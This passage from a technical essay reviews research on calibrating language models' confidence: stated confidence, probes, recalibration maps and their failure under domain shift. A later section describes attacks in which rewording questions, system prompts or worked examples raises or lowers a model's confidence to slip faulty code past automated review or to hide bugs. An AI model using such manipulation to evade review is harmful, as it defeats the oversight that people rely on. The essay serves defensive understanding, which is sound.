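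A model's stated confidence also depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense placed the same answer in either the model's own turn of the conversation or the user's, and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On average, confidence was 18.1 percentage points higher for answers presented as the model's own when models gave a percentage, and 26.8 points higher when they chose from phrases such as "very low" and "high". The paper's figure of "up to 26%" is an average over the six models, and for Qwen3 30B the gap with phrases was 46 points. GPT-5.2 had the same bias, with gaps of 11.2 points for percentages and 22.2 points for phrases.

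The researchers tested all four options of each question in this way, so three quarters of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong, and the model might never have chosen them. Even so, the result suggests that the team can easily improve calibration by pasting each fix into a new message, as if a colleague had written it, and asking for a confidence there. In the experiment, presenting answers as the user's lowered ECE by an average of 17.9 points when the model gave its confidence as a percentage. If the bias is constant, a map fitted on answers in the usual format could also correct it.

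Small changes in wording can matter more than a constant bias because they can change which answers get higher confidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked their Qwen2.5 models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels, and for a choice between answering and passing. The three measures should have ranked the questions similarly if they measured the same thing, but their rank correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, partly because 87% of the 0-to-100 ratings were 90 or higher.

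Some reasoning models seem steadier across confidence scales. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares three scales (0 to 9, 1 to 100, and low to high). The phrases that models used to propose an answer ranked in a similar order of confidence on all three, but the ranking of individual answers could still be less stable.

The language of the question can also matter. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated on a knowledge test in English. In African languages, token probability was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.429, compared with 0.561 for stated confidence.

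### How a model arrives at the number it states

Kumaran and colleagues traced where in Gemma 3 27B the stated confidence comes from. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break and a request for a confidence rating, in that order. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the later request. If the model worked out its confidence only when asked, changing those activations should barely affect the rating.

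Adding a direction associated with high confidence to the activations at the line break raised the rating, but the same change one token later did nothing. Transplanting the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into one that normally got a high rating lowered the second question's rating, although the text of the question and the answer stayed the same. Transplants between two questions with high ratings had no such effect.

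Next, they stopped the position that produces the rating from drawing on particular earlier tokens. Blocking the question and answer changed the rating about 10% of the time, no more than blocking an unimportant token did. Blocking the line break changed it about 21% of the time. This effect appeared only with a short prompt, probably because a long one gives the information other routes. The experiments suggest that Gemma makes an assessment as it finishes its answer, stores that assessment, and retrieves it when asked for a rating.

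This assessment reflects more than the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The assessment isn't necessarily more accurate, however, and in this experiment stated confidence ranked answers slightly less well than token probability did.

Miao and Ungar asked how closely stated confidence follows a model's chance of being right. They worked with three model families at 7 to 8 billion parameters and fitted two probes to each model's activations. One predicted how often the model would solve a question over 50 attempts. The other predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the question. Each probe has a vector of weights, *w*ₐ for accuracy and *w*_c for confidence, and the cosine of the angle between them measures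 how well they line up:

$$\cos(w_a,w_c)=\frac{w_a\cdot w_c}{\lVert w_a\rVert\,\lVert w_c\rVert}$$

A cosine of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 means that they are at right angles. In Qwen2.5 7B, the cosine between the two directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, so they were nearly at right angles.

Orthogonal directions can still give related readings. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations *h*, then

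$$\operatorname{Cov}(w_a\cdot h,\;w_c\cdot h)=w_a^{\top}\Sigma\,w_c$$

and this can be large even when *w*ₐ·*w*_c is zero. Miao and Ungar therefore ran further checks. They removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The strongest correlation they found between the two groups of directions was 0.40. In this model, then, the two quantities are related only weakly.

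They conclude that models state confidence poorly because they fail to report information they already have. This may be true of the models they tested, but they asked for confidence before the model had solved anything, and Kale's results suggest that asking afterwards usually works better. A larger model rating a finished answer can do better, as Gemma's AUROC of 0.71 shows. Models also don't always have much unreported information. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma's activations just before it answered multiple-choice questions predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for its recalibrated token probabilities.

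Miao and Ungar also report that the directions for high confidence and high accuracy, calculated by comparing average activations, were less aligned when the prompt asked for a rating and a solution in the same response. The cosine between them reached 0.26 when the model only rated its chances and fell as low as −0.63 when it had to do both. They call this "reasoning contamination", but their prompt asks for the rating first, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Its reasoning therefore can't be the direct cause. Asking for the confidence in a separate message is still an easy precaution.

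### Probes

To train a probe, the team has to choose which layer and which position in the text to take activations from. It chooses the layer by comparing results on a separate set of answers, and the middle layers are often best. A running probe adds very little computation, but the team would have to train a new one for every new model.

A probe also needs more labels than a recalibration map does. Kale trained probes on about 1,080 answers in each subject area, and Xi and colleagues used 10,000 questions. Those of Kale's probes that were applied after the answer ranked answers better than stated confidence did. Their ECE was also lower, by 0.17 on factual questions, 0.18 on logic and 0.06 on mathematics.

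The forecasting study by Sarfati and colleagues is a useful test because the probe and the model's stated confidence ranked answers equally well. The model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, gave probabilities for its predictions of news events. The prompt specified a score based on the Brier rule, so the model had no stated reason to exaggerate. On 3,020 forecasts, the AUROC was 0.756 for the probe and 0.758 for stated confidence, but the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for stated confidence. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true 44% of the time.

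The comparison slightly favours the probe, because it was trained on labelled forecasts while the stated confidence was not recalibrated. A recalibration map fitted on the same labels might have removed most of the difference in ECE. On two sources outside the training data, the probe still did better than stated confidence, although both signals got worse on Al Jazeera questions. ECE was 0.064 for the probe and 0.089 for stated confidence on Sky Sports questions, and 0.140 and 0.178 on Al Jazeera questions. The AUROC of stated confidence fell to 0.587 on the Al Jazeera questions, close to chance.

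Probes had a larger advantage over stated confidence in general-purpose models not trained for this task. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an AUROC of 0.783 and an ECE of 0.102, compared with 0.691 and 0.255 for stated confidence. For the smaller GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe also had a much lower ECE, but its lead in AUROC was no longer statistically clear after the researchers excluded forecasts whose reasoning already revealed the answer.

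Xi and colleagues compared a probe with a stated confidence that had its own map, a comparison the forecasting study lacks. They fitted the probe and the map on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied them unchanged to three other sets of factual questions. The right-hand columns show averages over those three sets.

| Qwen3-14B | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
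|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of the answer | 0.251 | 0.636 | 0.695 | 0.586 |
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic map | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.274 | 0.714 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.056 | 0.815 |

The map made stated confidence as well calibrated as the probe on the questions the map was fitted for. But the probe ranked answers better, and it stayed much better calibrated on the other sets, where accuracy was as low as 7%. The probe also gave a number for every answer, while Qwen's stated confidence was unreadable or missing for more than a quarter of the answers in one set.

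That advantage only partly carried over when Xi and colleagues applied the trivia probe to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, without new labels. The probe still ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.638 for stated confidence. But its ECE was 0.398, because its scale was fitted to questions the model got right 73% of the time, and the model got 94% of these problems right. Stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.045, mostly because it is usually high and accuracy happened to be high too. A new recalibration map could correct the probe's scale here, since its ranking was still good.

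The probe also misses wrong answers that the model gives consistently, and a recalibration map can't fix this. Xi and colleagues gave Qwen each question of a multiple-choice test with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average confidence was 0.67 and the model's stated confidence was 0.89. The probe's average was lower, at 0.57, when the model's choice changed with the order, even though 42% of those answers were right.

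This is probably because the probe mainly detects which questions the model can answer. On trivia-style questions where Qwen gave both right and wrong answers over ten attempts, the probe's AUROC for telling the right answers from the wrong ones was only 0.650, about the same as counting how often each answer came up. If the coding assistant writes five versions of a fix, a probe may help the team decide whether the task is too hard for the assistant, but not which version to ship.

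Some probes may detect little more than the topic of a question. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would agree, and compared them with a classifier that saw only the words of the question. At the earliest layer where each probe worked, it failed to beat the classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and task, including 9 of 11 that involved recalling facts. The result may not apply to Xi's probes, because Ghosh's did not predict correctness and ran before the model answered. Xi's probes beat a baseline built from response length, hesitations and other visible features. The team should also test a text-only classifier, because it is much easier to maintain than a probe.

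Xi and colleagues also used a method called self-distillation to train a model to state a probe's scores as its own confidence, so that activations are no longer needed after training. They replaced the confidence numbers in Qwen's own past responses with the probe's scores and trained the base version of the model on the edited responses. On the three question sets outside the training data, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113, and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.783. Like the probe, the new model misses consistent errors. The method also still requires open weights for training.

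### What the team should use

With a closed model, the team will mostly have to use stated confidence. It should ask for this in a separate message after each fix, using the same wording each time. Before fitting a recalibration map, it should check how many answers give the most common confidence value. If nearly all of them do, the team can instead ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals for 842 questions. On those questions, agreement among ten answers had twice the resolution of stated confidence and the best Brier score, but cost about ten times as much.

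If the team has open weights and at least a thousand labelled fixes, a probe is the better choice, provided it beats the text-only baseline. Token probabilities make sense mainly for short answers without reasoning, such as sorting a bug report into one of four categories. This advice assumes that the model has no incentive to mislead and has had no further reinforcement learning since the team collected the labels.

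| | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Token probabilities, which many providers withhold | Text only | Activations, so usually open weights |
| Labels | A few hundred, for the map | A few hundred, for the map | About a thousand or more |
| Computing cost | Almost none | A few extra tokens, or a second message | Very little per answer, but a new probe for each model |
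| Calibration before any map (ECE) | 0.11 to 0.42 on multiple-choice questions in chat format; 0.25 to 0.75 after reasoning | 0.09 on forecasts; 0.18 to 0.66 on factual questions | 0.04 on forecasts; 0.01 to 0.08 on factual questions; 0.40 on mathematics after training on trivia |
| Discrimination on trivia (AUROC) | 0.75 for short answers; 0.64 after reasoning | 0.53 to 0.68 in small models; 0.71 to 0.83 in larger ones | 0.95, but weak between answers to the same question |
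| Sensitivity to wording | Depends on the chat format and on which tokens count | High: the scale, the language and the apparent author all matter | No confidence question to word, but the order of the options still shifts it |

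## Testing the map on new tasks and domains

Suppose the team fitted its map on fixes to web applications and now wants to use the same assistant on embedded software. The model and the prompt stay the same, and nobody gains from distorting the confidence scores. Even so, the change in tasks alone can make the corrected scores worse than the uncorrected ones.

Afrin and Shihab cite *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) for the finding that calibration commonly degrades under distribution shift. This problem is older than language models, but it matters more for them because people use one model for many different tasks.

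Jin and colleagues measured the effect on token probabilities. They tested four open models on multiple-choice questions, using either a temperature fitted on similar questions or one fitted on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

| ECE on multiple-choice questions | Raw | Temperature from Alpaca | Temperature from similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.251 | 0.022 |
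| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.095 | 0.029 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.061 | 0.059 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.274 | 0.056 |

A temperature fitted on a different kind of question was worse than no correction for Llama and Vicuna, but for OLMo it worked almost as well as one fitted on the same kind. Without labels from the new task, a team can't tell whether such a temperature will help or hurt.

The same model can need opposite corrections on different tasks. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) tests three models that Imam developed. The models choose among fixed options and give each option a probability. The largest was overconfident by up to 9 percentage points on some sources of questions, including knowledge questions, and underconfident by up to 7 on others, including judgements of grammar. A single temperature reduced the error on only 7 of the 11 sources, and the best temperature for each source ranged from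 about 0.25 to 2.5.

Pooling the sources hid much of this miscalibration. ECE was 0.016 over all answers, but 0.035 when Imam measured each source separately and averaged the results, weighted by source size. The pooled figure was lower because overconfidence on some sources cancelled underconfidence on others. Our team should therefore check calibration separately for each kind of task it cares about.

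Changing the language seems to matter less than changing the task. When Imam's models answered matching questions in 26 languages, the gap between their confidence and accuracy varied about as much as it would by chance. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports only minor changes for GPT-5.4 after translation into an underrepresented language and somewhat larger losses for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on factual recall. Languages that a model handles poorly may be an exception, given the large errors on African languages in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*.

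### An audit of 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab tested many more combinations, using language models as judges. A small model answered each question. A judge then read the question, a reference answer and the small model's answer, and stated the probability that the small model was right. The questions came from eight domains: school mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning, summaries, programming, and common misconceptions.

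Each domain had 40 questions. The researchers fitted a map on 24 answers from one domain, the source, and tested it on 24 answers from another, the target. The target's other 16 answers served as a small labelled sample of the new domain. Testing eight judges on each of 56 ordered pairs of domains gave 448 primary transfers. Four larger judges added 224, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 56. Repeating the primary transfers with answers from a different small model added another 448.

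The table compares each map with raw confidence. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Map and fitting data | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse | Made worse in the repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, source | −0.147 | 13% | 8% |
| Platt, source | −0.052 | 34% | 24% |
| Isotonic, source | −0.078 | 33% | 22% |
| Temperature, all seven other domains | −0.163 | 17% | 9% |
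| Temperature, 16 target answers | −0.171 | 9% | 5% |
| Platt, 16 target answers | −0.136 | 12% | 11% |

Platt scaling usually beat temperature scaling in the earlier comparisons, where the fitting and test questions came from the same task. It was much riskier on new tasks and domains, probably because of its intercept. The intercept makes Platt scaling accurate on the task it was fitted for, but it also carries that task's success rate over to the next one. Suppose a judge gives every answer a confidence of 0.9, and 20% of the source answers are right. Platt scaling turns 0.9 into 0.2, which is off by 0.7 if 90% of the target answers are right. Temperature scaling can't push 0.9 below 0.5, so its error in the target domain would be at most 0.4.

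Source-fitted Platt scaling hurt the stronger judges on average. The four larger judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) had a raw Brier score of 0.299, where lower is better, compared with 0.414 for the primary eight. Source-fitted scaling raised the larger judges' score by 0.018 on average and made 55% of their transfers worse. It raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 0.052, from a raw score of 0.232. A judge whose confidence is already fairly accurate has less to gain from a correction, but a wrong correction can still make its confidence much less accurate. Platt scaling fitted on 16 target answers lowered the Brier score by 0.118 for the larger judges and by 0.052 for Claude, and made none of Claude's transfers worse. The audit included only one frontier model, so the trend is suggestive at best.

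The percentages in the table are rough. Each transfer had only 24 test answers, so chance alone could make a map look harmful. The 95% intervals are 18% to 48% for source-fitted Platt scaling, 2% to 26% for source-fitted temperature scaling, and 0% to 24% for the temperature fitted on target answers. The 448 transfers also reuse the same eight judges and eight domains, so they provide much less evidence than 448 independent transfers would. Most of the judges were small, all the questions were in English, and the models that wrote the answers had at most 1.5 billion parameters. The judges also saw a reference answer, which an assistant rating its own fix doesn't have.

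The advantage of having a few target labels seems more reliable than the exact rates. The temperature fitted on 16 target answers had the best average Brier score in both sets of answers, and it was best or tied for best in all ten random splits. But its lead over a temperature fitted on source data was small. In this audit, choosing temperature scaling over Platt scaling mattered more than having the 16 labels.

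### What accuracy and unlabelled data can't reveal

Before paying for labels, the team might look for cheaper warning signs. One is the accuracy gap, the difference in success rate between the old and new domains. If 80% of fixes worked in web applications and only 50% work in embedded software, the old map looks doubtful.

Afrin and Shihab work out when this inference is sound. Let π_t be the accuracy in the target domain and μ_t(*g*) the average corrected confidence there. The calibration error of the map *g* is the average distance between the corrected confidence and the true success rate at that confidence, and

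$$\mathrm{CE}_t(g)=\mathbb{E}_t\bigl|\Pr\nolimits_t(Y=1\mid g(S))-g(S)\bigr|\;\ge\;\bigl|\pi_t-\mu_t(g)\bigr|$$

The calibration error is at least the difference between average corrected confidence and overall accuracy. This is because the error averages the sizes of the gaps between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, while positive and negative gaps can cancel in the overall difference. If accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0.5 while average corrected confidence stays at 0.8, the calibration error is at least 0.3. If the assistant becomes less confident on the harder work and the average also falls to 0.5, the lower bound is zero. A drop in accuracy is therefore a warning only when confidence hasn't fallen with it.

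A map can also fail badly when there is no accuracy gap. In the earlier example, the success rates at 0.25 and 0.75 swap. Accuracy stays at 50%, but the calibration error of a map that leaves the confidences unchanged rises from 0 to 1/2. A new domain identical to the old one would also have an accuracy gap of zero, but the map would have no calibration error there, so the gap can't distinguish the two cases.

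Collecting more unlabelled data from the new domain can't solve this in general. Imagine that every new question looks the same and gets the same raw confidence. In one possible world 25% of the answers are right, and in another 75% are. A method that uses only old labels and unlabelled new questions has exactly the same data in both worlds, so it must return the same corrected confidence *q*. Its errors in the two worlds satisfy

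$$\left|q-\tfrac14\right|+\left|q-\tfrac34\right|\;\ge\;\tfrac12$$

At least one of them is therefore 1/4 or more. If the success rates are 0 and 1 instead of 1/4 and 3/4, the same argument gives a minimum of 1/2. A method without new labels therefore can't guarantee good results, but it can still achieve them in practice if it assumes something about how the new domain relates to the old one and the assumption happens to be true.

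In the audit, the accuracy gap only weakly predicted harm. Its correlation with the change that Platt scaling made to the Brier score was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 in the repeat with a different answering model. Computing the gap from the same answers used for testing would have raised the correlation to 0.44 and made the gap look misleadingly useful. The raw confidence's Brier score on the 16 labelled target answers better predicted how accurate the corrected confidence would be, in the repeat as well. Both measures require labels from the new domain, so neither saves the team any labelling.

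### Reweighting the old answers

Importance weighting is the repair for covariate shift described earlier, and it needs no new labels. The weight of each old answer depends on its full input *x*, which here means everything about the task and not just the confidence:

$$w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}$$

This is how common the input is in the target domain relative to the source. The method provably works if the probability of a correct answer for each input, *p*(*y* | *x*), is the same in both domains and every input in the target can also occur in the source. For any loss ℓ, such as log loss,

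$$\sum_{x,y}p_t(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell=\sum_{x,y}p_s(x)\,w(x)\,p(y\mid x)\,\ell$$

because *p*_s(*x*)*w*(*x*) is just *p*_t(*x*). Fitting a map to the weighted old answers is then equivalent, given enough data, to fitting it to labelled answers from the new domain.

Take the earlier case in which fixes marked 0.9 worked 95% of the time in familiar code and 60% of the time in unfamiliar code. The team fitted its map on an even mix, and the new work is four fifths unfamiliar. Familiar fixes get a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and unfamiliar ones 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. The weighted success rate is

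$$0.5\times0.4\times0.95+0.5\times1.6\times0.60=0.67$$

which is exactly the rate in the new work. The team needed no new labels, only the new proportions.

In practice, nobody knows the weights, so people usually estimate them. Afrin and Shihab trained a classifier to tell source questions from target questions by their words, and converted its probabilities into weights. On their real domains, weighting did not improve Platt scaling, which had an average Brier score of 0.362 with or without it. The classifier separated the two sets of questions almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0, so the source contained hardly any questions that resembled the target. After they capped the largest weights and rescaled the rest, all the weights were nearly equal.

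The lack of overlap in the question text is enough to explain the failure, so the failure doesn't prove that *p*(*y* | *x*) had changed between domains. A programming error is unlikely, because the same code had worked on constructed data with enough overlap. A different description of the questions might reveal more overlap, but the audit didn't test one.

Partial overlap has a cost too. A few heavily weighted answers can dominate the fit, and the usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

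$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\bigl(\sum_i w_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 100 old fixes, the weights of 0.4 and 1.6 reduce the effective sample to about 74. Larger shifts can reduce it to almost nothing. *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (2026) gives an example in which a shift divides the effective sample by more than 500, which would make 5,000 labelled answers equivalent to about ten.

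The team could reduce this loss by describing its tasks more coarsely, for example by programming language alone. But if the description leaves out whether the code was familiar, the weights can't correct for the change in the mix of familiar and unfamiliar code, a problem that *Sketched Calibration* calls leakage. Another compromise is to raise the weights to a power below one, which makes them more even but corrects only part of the shift. According to *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026), the best power depends on unknown features of the problem, including how severe the shift is.

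Importance weighting did no additional harm in the audit, but the repair for label shift did. Afrin and Shihab estimated the new success rate from the target's unlabelled confidences and adjusted the Platt map to match. This had helped on data with a pure label shift, but on the real domains it made the Brier score 0.023 worse than raw confidence on average, and it was harmful in 49% of the primary transfers. An easy repair is not a sufficient reason to assume label shift.

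### A certificate of failure

The lower bound on calibration error can also become a formal test. Afrin and Shihab estimate accuracy and average corrected confidence from labelled samples in both domains and subtract a margin for sampling error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the calibration error in the target is no smaller than

$$L(g)=|\hat\pi_t-\hat\pi_s|-|\hat\mu_t(g)-\hat\mu_s(g)|-|\hat\pi_s-\hat\mu_s(g)|-4\varepsilon_s-2\varepsilon_t$$

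or zero, if this is negative. The margins depend on the number of labels *n* in each domain and the number of maps *K* under test:

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\bigl(4(K+1)/\delta\bigr)}{2n}}$$

If *L*(*g*) exceeds the error the team will tolerate, the team has a certificate that the map has failed, but a small *L*(*g*) doesn't show that the map is good.

The margins make the test very weak. With six maps, δ = 0.05 and 16 labels in each domain, ε is 0.44 and the total deduction is about 2.7. An accuracy gap can't exceed 1, so the test could never reject a map. With 1,024 labels in each domain, the deduction is still 0.33, so certifying an error above 0.10 would require an accuracy gap of more than 0.43 even if the other terms were zero. In simulations based on the audit's records, the certificate detected 13% of the maps whose error exceeded 0.10. It detected 2% with 512 labels and none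 with 128.

Much of this weakness comes from including the source domain. The original bound compares accuracy with average corrected confidence in the target alone. Applying the same margins to that comparison would subtract only 2ε_t, which is 0.11 with 1,024 labels. A team with labels from the new domain would therefore do better to compare its success rate there with the map's average output. This simpler check still misses errors that cancel out, such as the swapped success rates.

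If the team has only 16 labels, fitting a new temperature is a better use of them than the certificate. In the audit, even a rough temperature estimate removed much of the overconfidence. But 16 answers are far too few to confirm that the new map is well calibrated, because the measured success rate alone can have a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The team could start with a temperature fitted on 16 fixes, have a person review the assistant's work in the meantime, and switch to Platt scaling once it has a couple of hundred labels from embedded software.

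### What happens as the shift grows

Image classifiers allow a more controlled test, because researchers can distort the same pictures by increasing amounts. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) fitted maps on ordinary photographs and applied them to versions with 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog and blur, at five levels of severity. For the EVA model, temperature scaling helped on ordinary photographs and mild corruptions, but it raised ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of severity and by 0.034 at the fifth.

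EVA's raw confidence was too low on ordinary photographs, so the fitted temperature raised it. Corrupting the images then reduced accuracy more than it reduced confidence. The raw model's underconfidence offset part of this error, but the map had removed that underconfidence. Mattei and Loureiro's rule against temperatures below 1 would have prevented this but left EVA underconfident on ordinary photographs.

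ResNet and ViT, two older designs, still benefited from recalibration on two sets of naturally different photographs. So whether a map does harm depends on the direction of both the original error and the shift. Most language models are overconfident, so their maps lower confidence. Such a map can still help on harder tasks, though it will probably correct too little. The greater danger is on easier tasks, where it may make a good assistant look unreliable.

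It may also be possible to prepare a map for unknown shifts. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including mammograms and satellite images. Adding unrelated pictures of textures to the fitting set, about one for every ten ordinary examples, improved calibration under shift whichever method they used to fit the map. Plain temperature scaling with these extra pictures did at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift, but on several tasks it made calibration worse on ordinary data. The benefit disappeared when the researchers averaged the predictions of several classifiers. The study doesn't test whether unrelated text would help a language model's map.

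### Methods that report better transfer

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) replaces correctness labels with agreement between two answers from the same model. The model answers each fitting question twice, and the label is 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. Isotonic regression then estimates how often answers with a given raw score agree. After fitting, the model answers each question only once. The method can recalibrate token probabilities directly, or train a predictor of agreement on the model's hidden activations and recalibrate the predictor's output.

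The researchers fitted both versions on one set of questions and tested them on another. The table gives ECE, averaged over models and pairs of question sets.

| ECE after a shift | New languages | New mathematics set | New question-answering set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw token probabilities | 0.135 | 0.101 | 0.290 |
| Token probabilities corrected by agreement | 0.081 | 0.140 | 0.180 |
| Hidden-state predictor corrected by agreement | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0.157 |

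The hidden-state predictor did best in all three columns, although its gain on mathematics was tiny. Corrected token probabilities did worse than raw ones on mathematics, so a map fitted elsewhere can still make estimates worse after the labels are replaced.

This method doesn't contradict the proof about unlabelled data, because it assumes that agreement tracks correctness. If *C* is the corrected confidence and *A* is the probability that a second answer would match, then

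$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Y\mid C]-C\bigr|\le\bigl|\mathbb{E}[A\mid C]-C\bigr|+\bigl|\mathbb{E}[Y-A\mid C]\bigr|$$

The method can make the first term on the right small, but it can't control the second, which is large when a model repeats the same mistake. Zollo and colleagues give a guarantee only for the first term, and it no longer holds when the questions change. A team can still measure agreement on the new tasks without labelling anything. When the fitting and test questions came from the same set, both versions had an average ECE of about 0.05 on mathematics. The main obstacle for our team is deciding when two fixes agree, since very different code can do the same thing.

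Other researchers change the model itself. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The reward penalised the squared difference between each confidence and its target. The first target was the model's success rate over several attempts at the problem, and the second was whether that particular answer was right. On three sets of questions from outside the training data, the expected calibration error (ECE) of their 7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.419 to 0.093, from 0.276 to 0.082, and from 0.720 to 0.296. The last set was so hard that the model got only about 5% right. The paper compares this training with other kinds of training but not with a map fitted on a few labels from the new task, so it doesn't show whether a team should prefer the training or the map.

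Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the four models from their temperature experiment with an objective that discourages very concentrated predictions. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, all four had a lower ECE on the multiple-choice questions than the original models, with values between 0.038 and 0.105, but Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%. Both training methods also require access to the model's weights, so a team using a closed model can't apply them.

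Probes don't reliably avoid the problem either. Kale trained predictors on hidden activations in one subject area (factual recall, logic or mathematics) and applied them to another. The gains in calibration were highly inconsistent. A new map is enough if the probe still ranks the new answers well, as Xi and colleagues' trivia probe did on mathematics. Otherwise, the team needs a new probe.

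## Testing the map against hostile prompts

The map can fail by accident in a new domain, but an outside contributor can also make it fail on purpose to get a faulty change into the team's code. Nobody will read the change if its corrected confidence reaches 0.8.

### What an outsider can change, and who gains

The question is usually the easiest part of the input for an attacker to change. For a coding assistant, it includes the bug report, the code and its comments, any of which a stranger may have written. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, can also affect confidence. A worked example, which shows the model how to answer and rate its confidence, can too. A developer may copy one from a shared collection without noticing that someone has altered it.

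The contributor gains from raising the model's confidence, but others gain from lowering it. An attacker could hide a real bug from Anthropic's Code Review by pushing the bug's score below 80. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) describe a lawyer who misses relevant past cases because an opponent lowers the confidence of the model she uses to find them. For our team, lowered confidence would mostly waste reviewers' time on good fixes.

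### Lowering stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu mainly tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, on 200 questions from each of three sets: medical exam questions, common misconceptions, and yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning. They asked the models for confidence in four ways: alongside the answer, after step-by-step reasoning, separately for each step, and as an average over three sampled responses. In their attacks, they made small changes to the wording and kept the ones that lowered confidence. They repeated some of the attacks on two larger models.

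| Model | Change to the question | Questions with lower confidence | Mean drop on those (points) | Right answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | Synonyms | 29.3% | 18.5 | 22.2% |
| Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 | Words replaced, swapped or removed | 42.5% | 17.6 | 42.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | Words replaced, swapped or removed | 32.5% | 13.2 | 26.6% |
| GPT-4o | Words replaced, swapped or removed | 46.7% | 11.9 | 25.0% |

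A drop of 18.5 points would lower a finding's score from 90 to 71.5, below Code Review's cut-off of 80. But some of these drops may be reasonable. The attack stopped when the model's answer changed, and the new answer may have deserved less confidence. The researchers rejected rewordings that a similarity measure rated too far from the original, but removing a word can still change what a question means.

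They therefore tested whether an attack could lower confidence without changing the answer. It did so on 38.5% of questions for Llama 3 8B, by 26.4 points on average, and on 39.5% for GPT-3.5, by 10.5 points.

Replacing words with synonyms lowered the model's confidence on about 10% of questions when it gave only an answer and a number, but on 53% when it rated each step. Rating each step also produced much lower confidence before the attack, so a method that reduces overconfidence can be easier to attack. When confidence was averaged across responses, synonyms lowered it on 43% of questions. Part of that may be luck, since sampled answers vary and an attacker who keeps trying will sometimes find a lower average.

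Changing the system prompt or the worked example worked better than changing the question. With the two simplest ways of asking, replacing words with synonyms lowered confidence on 24% of questions when done in the system prompt, 27% in the example, and about 11% in the question itself. An altered system prompt is also more dangerous because it applies to every later question.

Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss such attacks. Replacing and removing words raised GPT-4o's ECE from 0.097 to 0.229 when it reasoned step by step on the medical questions. But a different attack reduced its ECE from 0.256 to 0.158 on the yes/no questions when it gave only an answer and a number. The model had been overconfident on these questions, so the attack brought its average confidence down closer to its accuracy.

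### Raising confidence

Obadinma and Zhu designed their main attacks only to lower confidence, partly because most models already state high confidence, which leaves little room to raise it. This limited room matters less to our contributor, who needs only one bad fix to cross the threshold.

When a user's message openly asked Llama 3 8B to be overconfident, its average stated confidence rose from 87% to 100%. Nearly every answer then had the same stated confidence, so no map could separate right answers from wrong ones. When GPT-3.5 rated its confidence in each step, a user's claim to be completely confident raised the model's average from 69% to 97%.

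An attacker can also make the answer worse without targeting the confidence. On film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause mistakes, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 86%, while its average confidence fell only from 93% to 90%.

Persuasion in a conversation can have the same effect. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked models trivia questions and then sent messages urging them to change their answers. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, similarly suggested a plausible wrong answer. The table gives ECE before and after the message. The last column uses the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is correct.

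| Model and study | Token probability | Stated confidence | Probability of "True" |
|---|---|---|---|
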